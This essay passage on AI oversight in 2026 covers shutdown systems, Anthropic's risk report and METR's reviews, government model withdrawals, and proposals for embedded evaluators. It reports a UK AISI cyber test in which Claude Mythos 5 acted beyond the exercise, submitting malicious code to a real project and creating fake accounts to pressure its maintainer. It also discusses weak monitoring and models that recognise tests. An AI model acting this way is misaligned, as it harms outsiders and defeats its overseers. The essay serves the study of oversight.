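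OpenAI has since described a faster way to stop its models, a central system called *Control Room*. It halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself fails. But it can't shorten the time people need to understand an alert, or make them willing to interrupt an expensive training run when the evidence is unclear.

### The resignation of the person who led the safety reports

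Five days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned from the company. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. He thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted the kind of rigour people expect of a nuclear power plant. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, reports that Robinson repeated in a radio interview that the culture was broken.

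Robinson mainly argued against relying on trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that finding and fixing problems after deployment "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Digital Market Reports noted in October that OpenAI also said it slows down when needed.

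Both sides can point out that OpenAI paused training and shelved a model after something had gone wrong or a test had found a fault. Robinson objects that this will not be good enough once a single failure can be catastrophic. He is one person, and he may be unfair to a company he has just left. But he knew how the reports came about, which readers could not see from the finished versions. A minister who has only a launch report should therefore want to talk to the people who wrote it, including those who have left the company.

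### What a lay reader would have concluded from Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed models the company had by 15 July. It is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. One outside reader devoted most of a blog post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, to working out the misalignment argument alone. A busy leader would probably read the summary and learn that Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models as low. The company had raised its rating from very low, but thought the evidence might still support the lower rating.

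A leader who read further would find eight main claims. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had discovered. It also argued that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. A lay reader would reasonably conclude that people were safe because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, they were well aligned, and the company would catch them if they misbehaved.

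In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

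The difference matters for the next model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that limited capability has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to prevent a catastrophe. The lay reader thinks alignment and monitoring each have an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing, while a more sceptical reviewer puts each at 1 in 2. The lay reader estimates the total risk at 1 in 100,000 and the reviewer at 1 in 4,000, and both might call it low. If a new model is so capable that its limits no longer offer any protection, the lay reader's estimate rises to 1 in 100 and the reviewer's to 1 in 4.

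A leader who had read only the verdict would not know that it might no longer hold when the models improved. Even without any knowledge of machine learning, the leader could have uncovered the disagreement by asking each reviewer which single fact keeps the risk low and what would happen if that fact changed.

With its risk assessment, Anthropic included a list of limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also had its own AI model, Claude, review the assessment, and included that review. Claude may notice contradictions or missing evidence in a long document, and asking it costs almost nothing. But its approval should not count as an independent opinion, because a misaligned Claude would have a reason to approve, and an honest one might share blind spots with the Claude models under review.

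### Evidence that the public cannot see

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and the company could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, readers had to trust that Anthropic would also have allowed a much harsher review to be published.

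METR had better access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It used a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

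On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

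This is much better than redacting evidence without saying so, because readers know roughly how much they are missing. But they still cannot check METR's reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other specialists might have reached a different estimate from the same evidence.

Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that the outside review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic could have been about to reach the same conclusion anyway.

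Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. They could also see which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Developers would also learn from each other, since published reports are the main way they find out about competitors' safety work.

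Cotra also doubted that verifying companies' safety claims should be the first priority, because most of the claims were too vague to verify or disprove. She wanted outside groups to investigate their own questions and produce new evidence. Her approach also seems right for choosing an alignment solution. A reviewer who only checks a developer's argument may never think of the test that would refute it, and in the historical cases the tests that exposed false inventions came from outsiders.

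The November redactions show how hard this is. Anthropic's reason for them also concerned safety, since faster progress at other companies could increase the danger. A second group of outside specialists could have examined the redacted evidence in confidence and published only whether they agreed with METR. Readers would then at least know whether the estimate depended on one group's judgement.

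### What governments know when they intervene

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that called for a voluntary framework to let the US government access the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

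The public knows very little about the technical basis for these decisions. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials had discovered a dangerous ability, misunderstood a test result or acted for some other reason. Officials may have had good grounds for secrecy if the problem was a weakness that attackers could exploit. But the secrecy also means that other developers don't know what to avoid, and critics can't judge whether officials were right to let the models return.

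The episode shows that a government can stop a deployed model quickly. This power is useful only if officials know when to use it. Nineteen days is also a short time to find and fix a deep problem. The government was in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and without the technical evidence, outsiders cannot rule out that the dispute influenced the decision.

Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, employs researchers who can test models, but it cannot forbid a release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one of the institute's tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected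 real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August, and Anthropic published its assessment in October after studying the transcripts.

The institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), tested whether the model had attacked because it thought everyone involved was part of the simulation. In the original incident, the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The researchers replayed the scenario but told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, which is evidence against that explanation.

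Legislators without such help may get only the company's explanation. Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes a letter from Anthropic to Congress about incidents in which Claude had attacked outsiders. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this explanation, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. A member of Congress could not easily have found the error alone, but could have asked whether anyone had rerun the incidents with the configuration corrected.

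Laws in California and the European Union now also require developers to assess and manage severe risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet these requirements. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released, and in some cases it also covers models used internally, but only for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Calvin complained that Anthropic's equivalent contained no binding provisions on internal use. These laws may therefore have the least effect when a new model first gets access to a company's own systems.

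### Knowledge and authority in different hands

The table gives a rough judgement of each arrangement on the five features that seem to matter most.

| Body | Independence | Access to evidence | Expertise | Power to stop a model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal reviewers | Low | High | High | Through management | Depends on the launch schedule |
| OpenAI's board committee | Moderate | Depends on management | At least one expert in 2025 | Yes | Unclear |
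| METR at Anthropic | Disputed | High by November | High | No | Findings came months later |
| UK AI Security Institute | High | Moderate | High | No | Months for a full investigation |
| US Commerce Department | High from companies | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Acted within days or weeks |

No body in the table clearly has all five. The outside groups best able to judge a model have no power to stop it, and the government department with that power has not shown how well it can assess models. OpenAI's board committee comes closest, but it depends on management for information. The committee would be much stronger if it could hire its own testers and hear directly from employees who disagreed with a decision.

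METR's independence is disputed. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

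These objections are fair, but METR's ties to Anthropic did not stop it from criticising the company's evidence about misalignment, challenging its account of the early-warning threshold and telling readers how much METR could not see. The greater worry is that the ties may give both organisations the same blind spots. A second evaluator from a different background would help with this more than stricter rules about friendship.

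Good access cannot make up for a lack of suitable tests. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities with these tasks. METR therefore relied partly on trends and a little information from Anthropic when it judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. If a few weeks of testing cannot establish a model's abilities, it will be even harder to establish what the model would choose to do.

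Companies may find time the hardest thing to give outside reviewers. METR published its review of the misalignment argument 97 days after the date the risk report covered, and its review of automated research 16 days after that. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A careful outside opinion is of limited use if it arrives when the company is already moving on to the next model. Evaluators who work inside a company throughout the year could begin before the report was finished, but they might gradually adopt their colleagues' views.

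### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objected that Anthropic could send the evaluators away, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors.

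Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that could remove this difference. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators in. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause in development.

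This plan would combine knowledge with authority, which no outside body in the table clearly does at present. If the evaluators found a serious problem during training, they could tell officials with the power to stop it. The waiting period would also give reviewers time before a misaligned model could influence its successor, the danger Bowkis and colleagues emphasise. But the wait would last only 60 to 90 days, and METR's fairly lightweight review took 97 days to appear. The wait would be long enough only if evaluators were already familiar with the model when the wait began.

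David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. A large company can benefit from strict rules if they burden its smaller competitors more. For example, a fixed cost of $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Established companies could also influence the law to require tests they already pass.

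The charge deserves an answer, but a rule that suits Anthropic could still prevent a catastrophe. The proposal would also burden Anthropic, since waiting two or three months is expensive in a fast-moving market. It would apply only to companies at the frontier, which limits the damage to small firms. The strongest grounds for suspicion are in the details of the legislation. Mowshowitz relays Calvin's criticism that an earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October, would override important state laws and set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. A legislator should compare the text of any new bill with Amodei's description of it.

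Legislators can judge much of this without understanding alignment by asking who appoints and pays the evaluators, whether the evaluators can publish a disagreement, and whether the company can dismiss them. If an AI company controls all of this, Sacks's charge is mostly right, and so is Gyges's complaint that the evaluators would not be a real check. Both objections are much weaker if a public body appoints and pays the evaluators and smaller developers have a say in the rules. The public body would still need evaluators who understand the research, and most people with that knowledge have worked for the companies or know people who do.

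Even a well-designed law of this kind would mostly help officials reject dangerous models, not choose between alignment methods. Suppose one method works only on current models and another would also work on much more capable ones. If both produce a model that passes the review, the company is free to use the cheaper one, and the evaluators may have no reason to object. To compare the methods, the evaluators would have to examine how each is supposed to work on models that nobody has built yet, and the company would have to let them do this before committing to one.
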